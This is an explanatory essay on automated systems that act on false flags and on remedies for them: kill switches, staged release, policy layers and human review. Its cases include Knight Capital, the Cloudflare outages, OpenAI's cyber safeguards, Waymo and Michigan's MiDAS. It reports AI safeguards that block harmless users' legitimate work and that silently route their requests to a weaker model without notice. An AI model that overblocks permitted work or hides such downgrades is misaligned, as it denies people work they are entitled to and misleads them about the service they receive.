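Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies. It also had a warning in October 2011, when one desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost almost $7.5 million. Knight improved the controls on that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

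### Trading rules

The SEC adopted the American rule on such controls, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, and brokers had to comply from 2011, before Knight's accident. Under *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker's controls must reject orders that exceed its credit or capital limits, have an implausible price or size, or look like duplicates. The broker must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

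The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) justifies its rule with the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to notice, the algorithm has sent orders worth $720 million. Knight's router later made about 1,500 trades a second. The SEC estimated the initial technology cost of the rule at $51,000 for an average broker, most of whom only had to upgrade existing systems. Knight lost that much about every third of a second, though a large broker like Knight would presumably have paid more to comply.

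The 2011 text of the rule did not explicitly require a kill switch, but the SEC concluded that Knight had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The company had checked its own compliance in 2011 and found nothing wrong, but the check mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router failed.

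EU law requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the exchanges it uses. It must also know which algorithm, trader or client each order came from, so that it can cancel only the faulty ones. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, explains in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm with several trading systems doesn't need one button for all of them, as long as a single decision is enough to cancel the orders across them.

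Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have been enough at Knight, because the router would have kept sending new ones and the company would still have owned the shares it had bought. RTS 6 also requires arrangements for shutting down the algorithm and managing the remaining orders and positions.

RTS 6 also requires a trading system to switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. Knight's router, which made 19,000 trades per order, would probably have reached any reasonable limit very quickly.

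### What a working kill switch needs

A kill switch needs an owner who is always available and may use it without asking permission. Suppose an unnecessary 15-minute halt would have cost Knight $1 million in lost business. Fifteen more minutes of a real fault cost about $150 million. By the decision rule for acting at once, halting was worthwhile if the chance of a serious fault was above about 0.7%. Knight's staff could not have known these figures that morning, but a company can estimate them in advance and tell its staff how little evidence they need to use the switch.

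Under RTS 6, a firm's compliance staff must either have access to the kill function or be able to reach, at any time, someone who does. The firm must also limit the number of people with critical access to its systems, because an attacker could use the kill function to stop all trading.

The switch must also work when the system it controls has failed. McAfee's central update tool could not repair computers that its faulty update had cut off from the network. On the upload platform, a switch inside the classifier could fail along with it, but a separate gate between the classifier and the program that removes pictures would still work. According to the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), which reproduces the EU's rules for trading venues, an exchange must be able to cancel a member firm's orders at the firm's request if the firm is technically unable to cancel them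 itself.

Staff need to know what state the switch will leave the system in. As with an open circuit breaker, the company should decide beforehand what to do with flagged pictures. It also has to decide what happens to actions already waiting. If the switch only stops the software from scheduling more account closures, a wrongly flagged account already due to close at midnight will still close.

Regular tests should include heavy loads, since staff may need the switch when the system is busiest. Knight's main tool for monitoring its positions fell behind during high trading volumes and gave inaccurate reports. RTS 6 requires firms to test every year whether their controls, including the kill function, can handle twice the highest number of messages from the previous six months.

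Finally, someone has to decide when and how to restart. If the platform resumes where it stopped, its software may carry out the removals that staff wanted to prevent. The platform should instead discard the old flags and rescore the waiting pictures with the repaired classifier. A gradual restart, like Railway's, also avoids a sudden rush.

### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

After its outage in November 2025, Cloudflare promised repairs that included more global kill switches for its features. On 5 December, an existing kill switch caused another outage.

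Cloudflare was protecting customers against a newly discovered weakness in React, a widely used tool for building websites. The company's firewall had to examine larger requests, so engineers began gradually raising the size limit from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. An internal tool for testing new firewall rules could not handle the larger size, so the engineers decided to turn it off.

The tool ran through a rule with the action "execute", which evaluates another set of rules. Following the standard procedure, the engineers turned this rule off with a kill switch that Cloudflare had used successfully in several earlier incidents. But nobody had ever used the switch on an "execute" rule. The software correctly skipped the rule, but a later step looked for its results, found none and failed.

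The change reached the whole network within seconds. Every website that used both Cloudflare's older proxy and its standard set of firewall rules began to return error pages. The affected customers accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic. Automatic alerts came three minutes after the change, and engineers reversed it 21 minutes later. All traffic was back within another minute, about 25 minutes after the outage began.

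The bug had been in the software for many years. Even 100 successful uses of the switch on "block" rules would not have revealed it, because only an "execute" rule has results for the later step to collect. Testing the switch once on each type of rule would have been much more useful. The newer proxy was unaffected because it is written in a programming language that prevents this kind of error.

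The outage is poor evidence against kill switches in general, since Cloudflare had used this one to limit earlier incidents. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), written by a self-described fan of kill switches, makes the more modest point that every feature that makes a system more reliable also makes it more complex, and so can create new ways for it to fail.

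### Everywhere at once or step by step

Engineers normally introduce a change on a few machines first, so that a mistake affects few people. A kill switch usually has to act everywhere at once, which makes it one of the most dangerous changes to get wrong. Cloudflare's engineers rolled out the urgent security change gradually, but they used the immediate method to turn off a tool that had no effect on customers. Turning off the tool gradually would have had almost no downside.

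In a real emergency, whether to test the switch first depends on how much harm each minute of waiting does. Suppose the upload platform's classifier has the larger fault from the previous section and wrongly removes about 70 pictures a minute. Trying the switch on 1% of the company's servers for one minute before using it on the rest would allow about 70 more wrong removals. With a one in 100 chance that the switch breaks all uploads for 25 minutes, using it everywhere at once would cause about 1,700 failed uploads on average. If a minute is long enough to reveal the problem, the trial is worthwhile unless a wrong removal does more than about 25 times as much harm as a failed upload.

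Knight should have stopped everything at once. A one-minute trial would have cost it about $10 million. With the same one in 100 chance of a faulty switch, that would have been worthwhile only if a faulty switch could do more than $1 billion of damage.

A company can avoid much of this conflict by testing the switch gradually in quiet times. Each month it could turn off one rule of each type on a few servers, and then use the switch everywhere when it needs to. These tests help only if the relevant code runs during them. Knight installed its new code in stages over several days, but got no warning because the trading programme that used the marker did not begin until 1 August.

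After the December outage, Cloudflare planned to introduce configuration changes gradually too, with automatic health checks and quick rollbacks. It also planned better "break glass" methods, which let staff carry out critical operations when normal systems fail. The company had begun some of this work after the November outage but had not finished it.

Gergely argues in *Cloudflare’s latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)* that rolling out configuration changes gradually takes a lot of work and slows down every later change, so it makes little sense for small companies. As an example of what large companies can lose without gradual rollouts, he cites Datadog, a monitoring company that lost $5 million in 2023 after its machines installed an operating system update at about the same time. Spreading the machines over three cloud providers did not help, because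 all of them received the same update.

### The stop requirement in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

What counts as safe depends on the system. If an employer stops a program that ranks job applicants, hiring takes longer. If a public office stops a program that assesses benefit claims, people may go without money unless staff can take over. Unlike RTS 6, Article 14 doesn't require a yearly test of the stop function or a written policy for using it. A developer could therefore overlook a defect like Cloudflare's, where the switch worked on some types of rule but not on another.

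The requirement covers AI in products that are subject to EU safety law and systems used in certain sensitive fields. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples of these fields. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) adds credit assessment and law enforcement.

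The listed fields don't include removing pictures, filtering email or closing social media accounts. They also don't include fraud detection, which the Act excludes from its entry on credit assessment. Article 14 therefore probably doesn't require a stop function for many of the classifiers that automatically block, quarantine or ban, even if they affect millions of people.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left Article 14 unchanged but delayed its application until 2 December 2027 for systems in the sensitive fields and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. An employer could therefore keep using a program that went on the market in November 2027 for years without a stop function. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August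 2030 even if their design stays the same.

The European Union also exempted machinery from the direct application of the high-risk rules. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements that reflect those rules, including the rule on human oversight, to the law on machinery. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

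## Separating detection from response

Circuit breakers and kill switches stop a stream of wrong actions after it has begun. A company can also make each action depend less on the flag that prompts it by separating detection from the decision to act, which is called decoupling. The classifier returns what it found and how likely the finding is to be right. Separate software, called the policy layer, then chooses an action based on the stakes, the state of the system and whether the action can be undone.

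### The same flag, handled two ways

On the upload platform, the coupled version needs only two lines:

```
if score(picture) >= 0.9:
    remove(picture), add_strike(owner)
```

A decoupled version might look like this:

```
function choose_action(finding, owner, platform):
    if finding is missing:               return "publish, scan again later"
    if finding.chance < 0.02:            return "publish, log"
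    if finding.model is on trial:        return "publish, log"
    if owner is exempt:                  return "publish, alert a moderator"
    if finding.chance < 0.50:            return "hold for a moderator"
    if platform.hidden_this_hour >= 10:  return "hold for a moderator"
    return "hide, tell the owner"
```

The software checks the lines from the top and uses the first one that applies. A held picture stays invisible until a moderator reviews it, and a hidden one stays invisible unless the owner appeals. The "chance" is the probability that the flag is right, not the raw score. No line deletes a file or closes an account, because those steps need a separate decision.

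How much this helps depends on how well the classifier separates strong flags from weak ones. Only 95 of the platform's 10,095 daily flags are right. Suppose they fall into three groups:

| Chance that a flag is right | Right flags per day | Wrong flags per day | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 36 | 4 | Hide |
| 8% | 40 | 460 | Hold |
| 0.2% | 19 | 9,536 | Publish and log |

The coupled version removes 10,000 harmless pictures a day. The decoupled version hides four and holds 460 for review, and a moderator can check all the held pictures in a little over four hours. However, it also leaves 19 more harmful pictures up each day until someone reports them.

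Cloudflare already separated bot detection from response before the outage of November 2025. Its model produced a score, and each customer's rule determined the action. The system still failed on the older proxy, which reported missing scores as zeros. The classifier therefore needs a way to report "unknown", which the first line of the function allows for. In its plan of December 2025, Cloudflare proposed letting traffic through with "a passable classification" if the bot module fails. That suits most websites, but a customer under bot attack might prefer to block traffic.

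### Trying a rule before it acts

A new classifier or rule can first run in detection-only mode, where the software logs every finding but takes no action. Reviewing the log reveals definitions that are far too broad. Anyone who read a few minutes of such a log would have noticed Proofpoint's faulty phishing rule.

Harm continues during the trial. If an older classifier keeps working in the meantime, the platform misses only the improvement, but if there is no older classifier, all 100 harmful uploads a day get through. The trial also can't show what happens once the actions begin, because users don't appeal removals that never happened and attackers don't adapt to them.

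The next step is a staged release, in which the new version first acts on a small part of the traffic. In a 1% stage, the bad update from the circuit breaker example would remove about 42 pictures an hour instead of 4,170.

Before its outages, Cloudflare released new software in stages but did not do the same for configuration, the settings and data files that the software reads. Software went first to employees' traffic and then to growing shares of customers, starting with free users, and the system could reverse a release automatically. A new security rule, by contrast, reached 90% of servers within seconds. Cloudflare identified this speed as the main thing the November and December outages had in common.

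In May 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had finished the repairs. A new tool, Snapstone, packages configuration changes, releases them in stages and reverses them if measurements of the network's health get worse. The company expects that the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it.

A staged release would plausibly stop for a fault that produces error pages. But the release of a classifier that wrongly blocks 2% of human visitors would continue unless someone was measuring blocked visitors. Each team at Cloudflare chooses its own measurements, so that choice matters as much as the stages.

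Small stages also make it harder to see faults that affect small groups. In the earlier example, a bad update flagged all 500 pictures that a breastfeeding support group uploaded each hour. In a 1% stage, this would raise flags from about four an hour to about nine, a level that also occurs by chance every day or two.

Staged release also delays updates. Cloudflare issues a new bot detection file every five minutes. If the stages took half an hour, the last customers to get each file would always be using information half an hour old. Some customers also have to receive each release first, and in Cloudflare's Workers runtime, which runs customers' programs, those are the free customers.

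### From mild to severe actions

A company might respond in graduated steps, starting with logging, then a delay, an identity check, a limit on some features, and finally removal or a ban. This keeps it from imposing a severe penalty on weak evidence. Under the rule *C*/(*B* + *C*), a step that does little harm when it is wrong requires little certainty. However, the company has to set and maintain more thresholds, and a determined offender gets more chances.

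Google's wrongful lockouts show where an identity check could fit. On 28 November 2026, Noah Dunnagan, who works at Railway, reported that Google had banned his account, cutting off his access to Gmail, Google Photos and Antigravity, an AI coding tool. According to TechRadar's *Google admits it's been banning accounts by mistake*, Google told him that a bot might have created the account. Google later attributed the ban to a false positive in an automated scanning system and said it was unrelated to his use of AI. Senior people at Google noticed the case and restored the account, but most owners cannot count on that happening.

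Google promised to expand SMS verification, in which an owner enters a code sent to a phone, so that people can appeal more quickly. The same check would do more good before a lockout. Suppose Google's system suspects 1,000 accounts, of which 900 belong to bots and 100 to people. If 95% of the people and 10% of the bots pass the check before any lockout, 5 people are wrongly locked out instead of 100, while 90 bots keep their accounts. If the check is available only after a lockout, all 100 people lose access for a while. In either case, the check doesn't help someone who no longer has the registered phone number.

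Companies should also take reversible actions before irreversible ones, for instance by hiding a picture for a month before deleting it. This limits errors that nobody can correct, but it also means storing harmful material for longer.

Reversible actions can take a long time to reverse. Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's status messages from 5 and 6 June 2026, when OpenAI wrongly suspended some users. OpenAI reported that it had restored access less than six hours after the problem began. Two hours later, it was still finding more affected users and repairing their subscriptions and credits, and it closed the incident after almost 17 hours. The messages don't give a cause, so a classifier may not have been involved. A company can make such repairs easier by leaving subscriptions and stored data untouched until a suspension has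 lasted several days.

### OpenAI's cyber safeguards

OpenAI uses a ladder of this kind for computer security, where defenders and attackers may make identical requests. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in code, which could come from a programmer who wants to fix them or from someone who wants to break in.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, in February 2026, it used classifiers to detect suspicious activity and rerouted high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, an older and less capable model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* predicted that the rerouting would affect a very small portion of traffic and acknowledged that it might catch legitimate work. A user whose legitimate request is flagged by mistake is usually much better off with a weaker answer than with a refusal or a ban.

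Some users found the rerouting hard to notice. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a paying subscriber reports that the service suddenly became slower and felt different one afternoon. The subscriber switched on detailed logs and found an entry from 12 February that listed GPT-5.2 as the model that had answered. The subscriber writes that the rerouting later returned, even though they had verified their identity with OpenAI.

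Other users blamed a bug that flagged too many people. *Cyber Safety* doesn't mention a bug or say how many requests were wrongly rerouted, so the cause and size of the February problem are unclear. It does show that the notices came late, since only a test version of OpenAI's command-line program told users about rerouting at first. The other versions were to follow within days. The safeguard also applied to whole accounts, but OpenAI planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases.

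For GPT-5.6, released later in 2026, OpenAI changed the procedure so that a suspicious request triggers an additional automated check while the user waits. If the answer passes, the user receives it after a delay. Otherwise, the user sees a message saying that the content can't be shown. Users may also be able to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but weaker model. OpenAI promises that Codex, its programming tool, will not use this option to switch models without telling the user.

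As a further step, OpenAI may temporarily check everything that accounts with many suspicious requests send to its two stronger GPT-5.6 models, including requests unrelated to security or biology. It tells users that a notice doesn't by itself mean they have broken its rules. This separates detection from response, because a flag leads to a closer look before anyone treats it as an offence.

### Second signals, caps and exemptions

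A company can require a second, independent signal before it takes a severe step. This limits errors that only one classifier makes, but it also loses some correct detections. If two classifiers each catch 95% of harmful uploads and their misses are independent, both flag only about 90% of those uploads. Two models often share errors, so a different kind of evidence is usually more useful than a second classifier's output on the same image.

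OpenAI's Trusted Access program lets people who do security work verify their identity and then use the models for requests that might otherwise trigger the safeguards. Verification can settle cases that no classifier could settle from the words alone. However, a verified account can be stolen, and some legitimate users don't want to prove their identity. OpenAI conceded that the program "may not be a good fit for everyone".

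A cap on actions per hour limits the damage from a shared fault. The software in the pseudocode can hide at most ten pictures an hour and normally hides fewer than two. If a bad update made the classifier almost certain that 4,000 harmless pictures should be hidden, the software would hide ten and hold the rest for moderators. Unlike a circuit breaker, the cap leaves the function running at a limited rate. However, the moderators would need about 33 hours to check the held pictures.

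Exemptions protect the few cases in which a wrong action would do exceptional harm. McAfee's software should have required further confirmation before quarantining a file that Windows needs. Google Cloud could keep a list of customers whose accounts support many other businesses, and call them before suspending their accounts.

Attackers will look for exemptions to exploit. An exemption should therefore cover only the automatic action, so that the classifier still examines the file or account and staff still receive an alert. For files, the software should also check the publisher's digital signature, since anyone can copy a name. A valid signature isn't proof either, because the attackers in the Microsoft Defender case had obtained certificates from DigiCert itself.

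### How far a penalty reaches

The harm from a false positive also depends on how severe the penalty is. After Dunnagan's lockout, Google said that people who break the rules for Antigravity or Gemini, its AI model, lose access to those products before they lose their whole account. Someone whom Google wrongly suspects of misusing Gemini would then still have their email and photos.

This rule would not have helped Dunnagan, because the false positive concerned the account itself, not his use of an AI product. Google could still have chosen a narrower penalty for a suspected bot, such as stopping the account from sending mail while letting the owner read it. However, a real offender under a narrow penalty can carry on elsewhere.

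When a company builds products on OpenAI's models, OpenAI can limit a penalty to one of the company's users. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that suspicious activity above certain thresholds can lead to a temporary loss of access to the most capable cyber models. If the company sends a separate identifier for each user, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without such identifiers, the whole company may lose access. One user's activity could therefore cut off all of a company's 5,000 users for up to seven days, unless support staff restore access sooner.

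This gives companies a good reason to send the identifiers, but it also means the scope of a penalty can depend on a technical choice that affected users never saw.

### What decoupling costs

Software can select an action in milliseconds, so separating this step from detection gives attackers little extra time. This matters because the fastest intruders need less than a minute. If a further check takes longer, a company can often hold the suspicious request until the check is done. OpenAI withholds the answer until its additional check has finished, so an attacker gains nothing from the delay. A bank gets the same advantage by holding a transfer for an hour.

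The objection is stronger against trials and staged releases, since attackers can exploit a new weakness while a company is still testing its defence. Cloudflare's work on 5 December was urgent for this reason. The company now stages its releases "in most cases", which leaves room for emergencies, although a hurried change is also more likely to contain a mistake.

Companies may also use mild actions so often that their combined harm exceeds that of a few severe ones. In the bank example, 300 needless holds harm honest customers as much as one wrongly closed account. OpenAI reports that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. It acknowledges that the safeguards inconvenience harmless users, and offers the retry on a weaker model partly for that reason.

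This is consistent with the objection but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI also wanted stronger protection against attackers who adapt. The figure doesn't show how many of the additional blocks were wrong. A company can guard against overuse of mild actions by limiting the total harm from wrong ones, calculated as their number multiplied by the harm each one does.

Silent downgrades are hard to contest, as the rerouting in February showed. Users who get a slightly worse answer may blame the model or their own question, and they can't appeal an action they don't know about. OpenAI's later notices largely address this problem. But clicking "thumbs down" on a response doesn't lift the checks on an account, and users who are repeatedly blocked have to write to support.

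A notice also helps little if it gives no reason. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, horiyuko157 complains of a warning without details after ordinary work on web pages. *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive* describes a user losing an account in June 2026 for testing the security of their own team's app, then receiving a final rejection on appeal. Nobody has verified either story. OpenAI has some reason to be vague, since a precise explanation would teach attackers what to avoid. It could still identify the request that triggered the action, which attackers can often work out anyway by repeating their requests one at a time.

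The policy layer can also fail, as Discord's bug showed, but it is much easier to test than a classifier. The function at the start of this section has only 25 combinations of conditions, and software can try them all in a moment. This test shows whether the function selects the right action, but not whether the rest of the system carries it out. To check that, a company needs test accounts that it regularly flags, penalises and restores.

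People must also be able to change the policy when the detector has failed. During the November outage, some Cloudflare customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's check for bots, which had also failed. Cloudflare's staff had similar trouble reaching their tools. By May 2026, Cloudflare had built backup ways to authorise access to 18 important services, and more than 200 employees had practised using them in a drill.

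Companies also have to decide whether the policy layer should fail open or closed. For AI agents that can take sensitive security actions, OpenAI advises its customers to fail closed if neither a person nor an automated system can review the action. Cloudflare's bot detection, by contrast, now fails open as a last resort. Both choices are sensible because an agent's action can usually be delayed, while people visiting a website usually won't wait to get in.

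Little published evidence shows how well such arrangements work in practice. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 academic and industry sources on how organisations monitor their models after launch. Of the 78 that presented a method or tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation and only nine tested it in live operation. They also found that software now does much of the detecting, while people still do much of the investigating and responding.

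## Human review between flag and action

The decoupled software on the upload platform sends doubtful pictures to a moderator. This loosens the coupling only if the moderator can change what happens next, which requires four things:

1. The reviewer has enough time for each case.
2. The reviewer has information beyond the classifier's score.
3. The reviewer has the authority to refuse the action.
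4. The refusal reaches the people or software that carry out the action, before they act.

Moderators can settle the case in seconds if they see the beach photograph, but they have no basis for disagreeing if they see only "sexual content, 0.91". Even moderators who are allowed to reject flags will reject fewer if doing so takes three extra clicks and a written reason, and the company pays them by the number of cases they finish. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends that overriding the system should not harm reviewers' careers. Discord's staff could recognise a harmless picture and clear the account, but a bug kept their decisions from lifting the bans.

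### A backlog of 88,000 pictures

Suppose the upload platform removes a picture only after a moderator agrees. Its classifier flags about 10,100 uploads a day. The moderators work a combined 100 hours a day and can check 12,000 uploads at 30 seconds each, so they keep up on a normal day.

Then a bad update raises the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1% for one day. The classifier flags about 100,000 uploads and the moderators check 12,000, leaving 88,000. Engineers fix the classifier overnight, but the moderators have time for only 1,900 extra cases a day, so clearing the backlog takes about 46 days.

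During those weeks, new flags also have to wait for review. If the moderators start with the oldest cases, a picture flagged on the morning after the fault waits more than seven days. If flagged pictures stay visible until someone checks them, about 700 harmful ones are soon online at any given time. If the platform hides them instead, the owners of harmless pictures have to wait for them to reappear.

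The moderators could also try to finish all 100,000 cases on the first day, but they would have only 3.6 seconds for each. A shared fault therefore reduces the time available to review each case when the platform most needs careful review.

Hiring 20% more moderators would more than double the team's spare capacity. The team could then handle 14,400 cases a day and clear the backlog in about 20 days. But no company will pay for ten times the moderators it normally needs. It is much better to treat the burst as one fault, discard the day's flags and rescore the uploads with the previous classifier. That leaves about 10,100 cases, which the team can check in a day.

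### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

A similar backlog stopped Waymo's driverless taxis on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) says in its filing to California's utilities regulator that the car waits until someone answers.

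This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and the assistants took longer to answer, so some cars stood still at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most crossings had still gone well.

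Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Some had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Waymo had only 829 vehicles in the area during those hours, so the Authority probably counted stops as cars. The two accounts agree better on the worst cases. Waymo says the car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, which leaves about 63, and the Authority counts at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve.

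According to the Authority, some of the stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires. City staff who tried to reach Waymo also had to wait in a queue. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports 31 calls to the company's hotline for emergency services and one wait of 53 minutes.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the team two months later at about 70 assistants worldwide for 3,000 vehicles. Suppose each car normally asks one question an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, which keeps 25 assistants busy. If 800 cars in one city start asking ten questions an hour, the work requires 85 assistants. The question rates are invented, but they show how a team with plenty of spare capacity can fall behind when about a quarter of the fleet meets the same problem.

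Waiting for approval is often the cautious choice for a flagged photograph. But a car that waits in an intersection blocks everyone behind it, so waiting by default did harm whenever nobody answered in time.

Waymo's main remedy was to have its cars request human review less often. It can now mark a whole region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and replaces many decisions about single intersections with one about the region. A sudden rise in requests triggers an alert. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the cars can safely make fewer requests. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered the senator's questions disclosed how often their assistants intervene.

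### Do reviewers correct the software?

Even reviewers who have enough time may follow a wrong recommendation, or miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Both errors can result from automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output and to discount information that contradicts it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. Participants with a favourable attitude to AI corrected fewer errors, and participants corrected errors less often when doing so took extra effort. The design of the moderators' screen can therefore matter as much as their skill, and "agree" should not be easier to click than "disagree".

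Experiments with the general public may exaggerate automation bias. In the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found the bias and four did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four studies that found none all tested experts on tasks from their own work. Other studies of such experts did find the bias, but the evidence was much weaker. The survey suggests that many of the online workers may have had no reason to check carefully.

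Expertise doesn't remove the danger. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI system showed them a wrong answer. Content moderators know their task well but often work under the same time pressure as online workers.

People can also rely on a system too little. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a study of judges in Kentucky who at first adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations and later returned to their old habits. Returning to those habits protected defendants from the tool's mistakes only if the judges' own habits were better. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that frequent false alarms often cause people to disregard a system. On the upload platform, where 99% of flags are wrong, a tired moderator is more likely to leave every flagged upload up than to remove them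 all.

Even small error rates among reviewers matter when few flagged items are harmful. Suppose the platform's moderators judge 95% of flagged pictures correctly, harmful and harmless alike. Each day they remove 500 of the 10,000 harmless pictures and about 90 of the 95 harmful ones, so only 15% of the removals are right. That is far better than the 0.9% without review, but a company that called every removal "human-verified" would be wrong about most of them. If the moderators were right 99.5% of the time, about two thirds of the removals would be justified.

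*Trusting the Tool* summarises earlier experiments in which people relied less on an AI's wrong advice if they had to make their own decision before seeing it. Explanations also reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone, but in other cases they made people rely on the AI more.

Hiding the score is not enough to make moderators decide first, because they know every picture in their queue was flagged. The platform would have to mix in pictures the classifier passed. If one picture in ten were unflagged, the team would have about 1,100 more cases a day, which would use more than half of its spare capacity.

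A company also needs to test whether its reviewers catch errors. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that itself needs testing, including its timing and the ways it can fail. The share of flags that reviewers reject is a poor test by itself. If 97% of flags are right, reviewers who reject 3% may be doing excellent work, but on the upload platform the same 3% would mean they were approving nearly every error. The company can test reviewers in both situations by planting cases with known answers. If it adds 50 harmless pictures marked as flagged and the moderators remove 20, the review process needs fixing, whatever the overall rejection rate.

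### Unemployment fraud in Michigan

Between October 2013 and August 2015, the US state of Michigan made most of its unemployment fraud decisions without human review. Its computer system, MiDAS, followed written rules, so its errors did not come from a learned model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the software flagged discrepancies in a claimant's records, sent a questionnaire, decided whether there had been fraud and started to collect the money. It could intercept tax refunds and take part of a person's wages.

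Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of a later judgment, adds that failing to return the questionnaire led to a finding of fraud, as did certain multiple-choice answers. A claimant who had moved and never saw the questions could therefore be found to have committed fraud. The questionnaire should have added information, but the system treated a missing reply as proof of fraud, which coupled the flag very tightly to the action.

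The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) separates them by how the agency had handled them:

| Who handled the case | Cases | Share reversed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |

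An error rate of 93% also circulated. According to the Associated Press (2017), it came from an earlier stage, when the state had reviewed 22,427 cases.

The difference between 85% and 44% suggests that investigators prevented many wrong findings, but the agency did not choose at random which cases to refer to them, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Even 44% is far too high for accusations of fraud, and it shows that review by an investigator did not guarantee a sound decision.

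The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat. The software may often have flagged incorrect payments accurately, but the fraud findings were still wrong because fraud requires intent. A mismatch between two wage records can't establish intent, so someone needed to ask the claimant and consider the answer before finding fraud.

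The agency stopped the automatic decisions in August 2015 and left fraud findings to trained staff. Its decisions in general were still not reliable. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency decisions they heard on appeal. That figure covers decisions of all kinds, not just fraud findings, and people appeal mainly when they think they can win. The agency said that hearings often bring out facts it did not have, which again points to missing information.

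Claimants sued the agency's staff over losing their money without prior notice or a hearing. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled for the supervisors because the claimants had not shown that the procedures broke any clearly established law. The ruling therefore offers little guidance on how much human review US law requires.

### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use Omnilert, a system that searches camera images for guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025, it falsely flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who was waiting outside Kenwood High School after football practice with a bag of Doritos. Human reviewers corrected the alarm within two minutes, but armed police still came.

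Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 two school safety officials and a police representative had cancelled it. At 7:17 the school's principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23. Police pointed guns at Allen and three friends, handcuffed them and found no weapon. (CBS News puts the cancellation after the search, but both the official timeline and the students' lawsuit put it before.)

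Three people reviewing the alert could see the image, had time to look at it and had the authority to cancel. But the alert had gone to 15 people at once, and the cancellation did not withdraw it.

According to the Baltimore Banner, the state's inspector general for education found that the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video and enlarged the image. Someone doing this on a phone could easily overlook the later text cancelling the alert. The principal told investigators that she noticed that text only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

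The students, who sued in November 2026, give a different account. Their complaint accuses the principal of overriding the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, but no court has ruled on this. Either the cancellation never reached her, or she knew about it and the district had left her a way around it. In both cases, a call from a school was enough to send police despite the responsible reviewers' decision.

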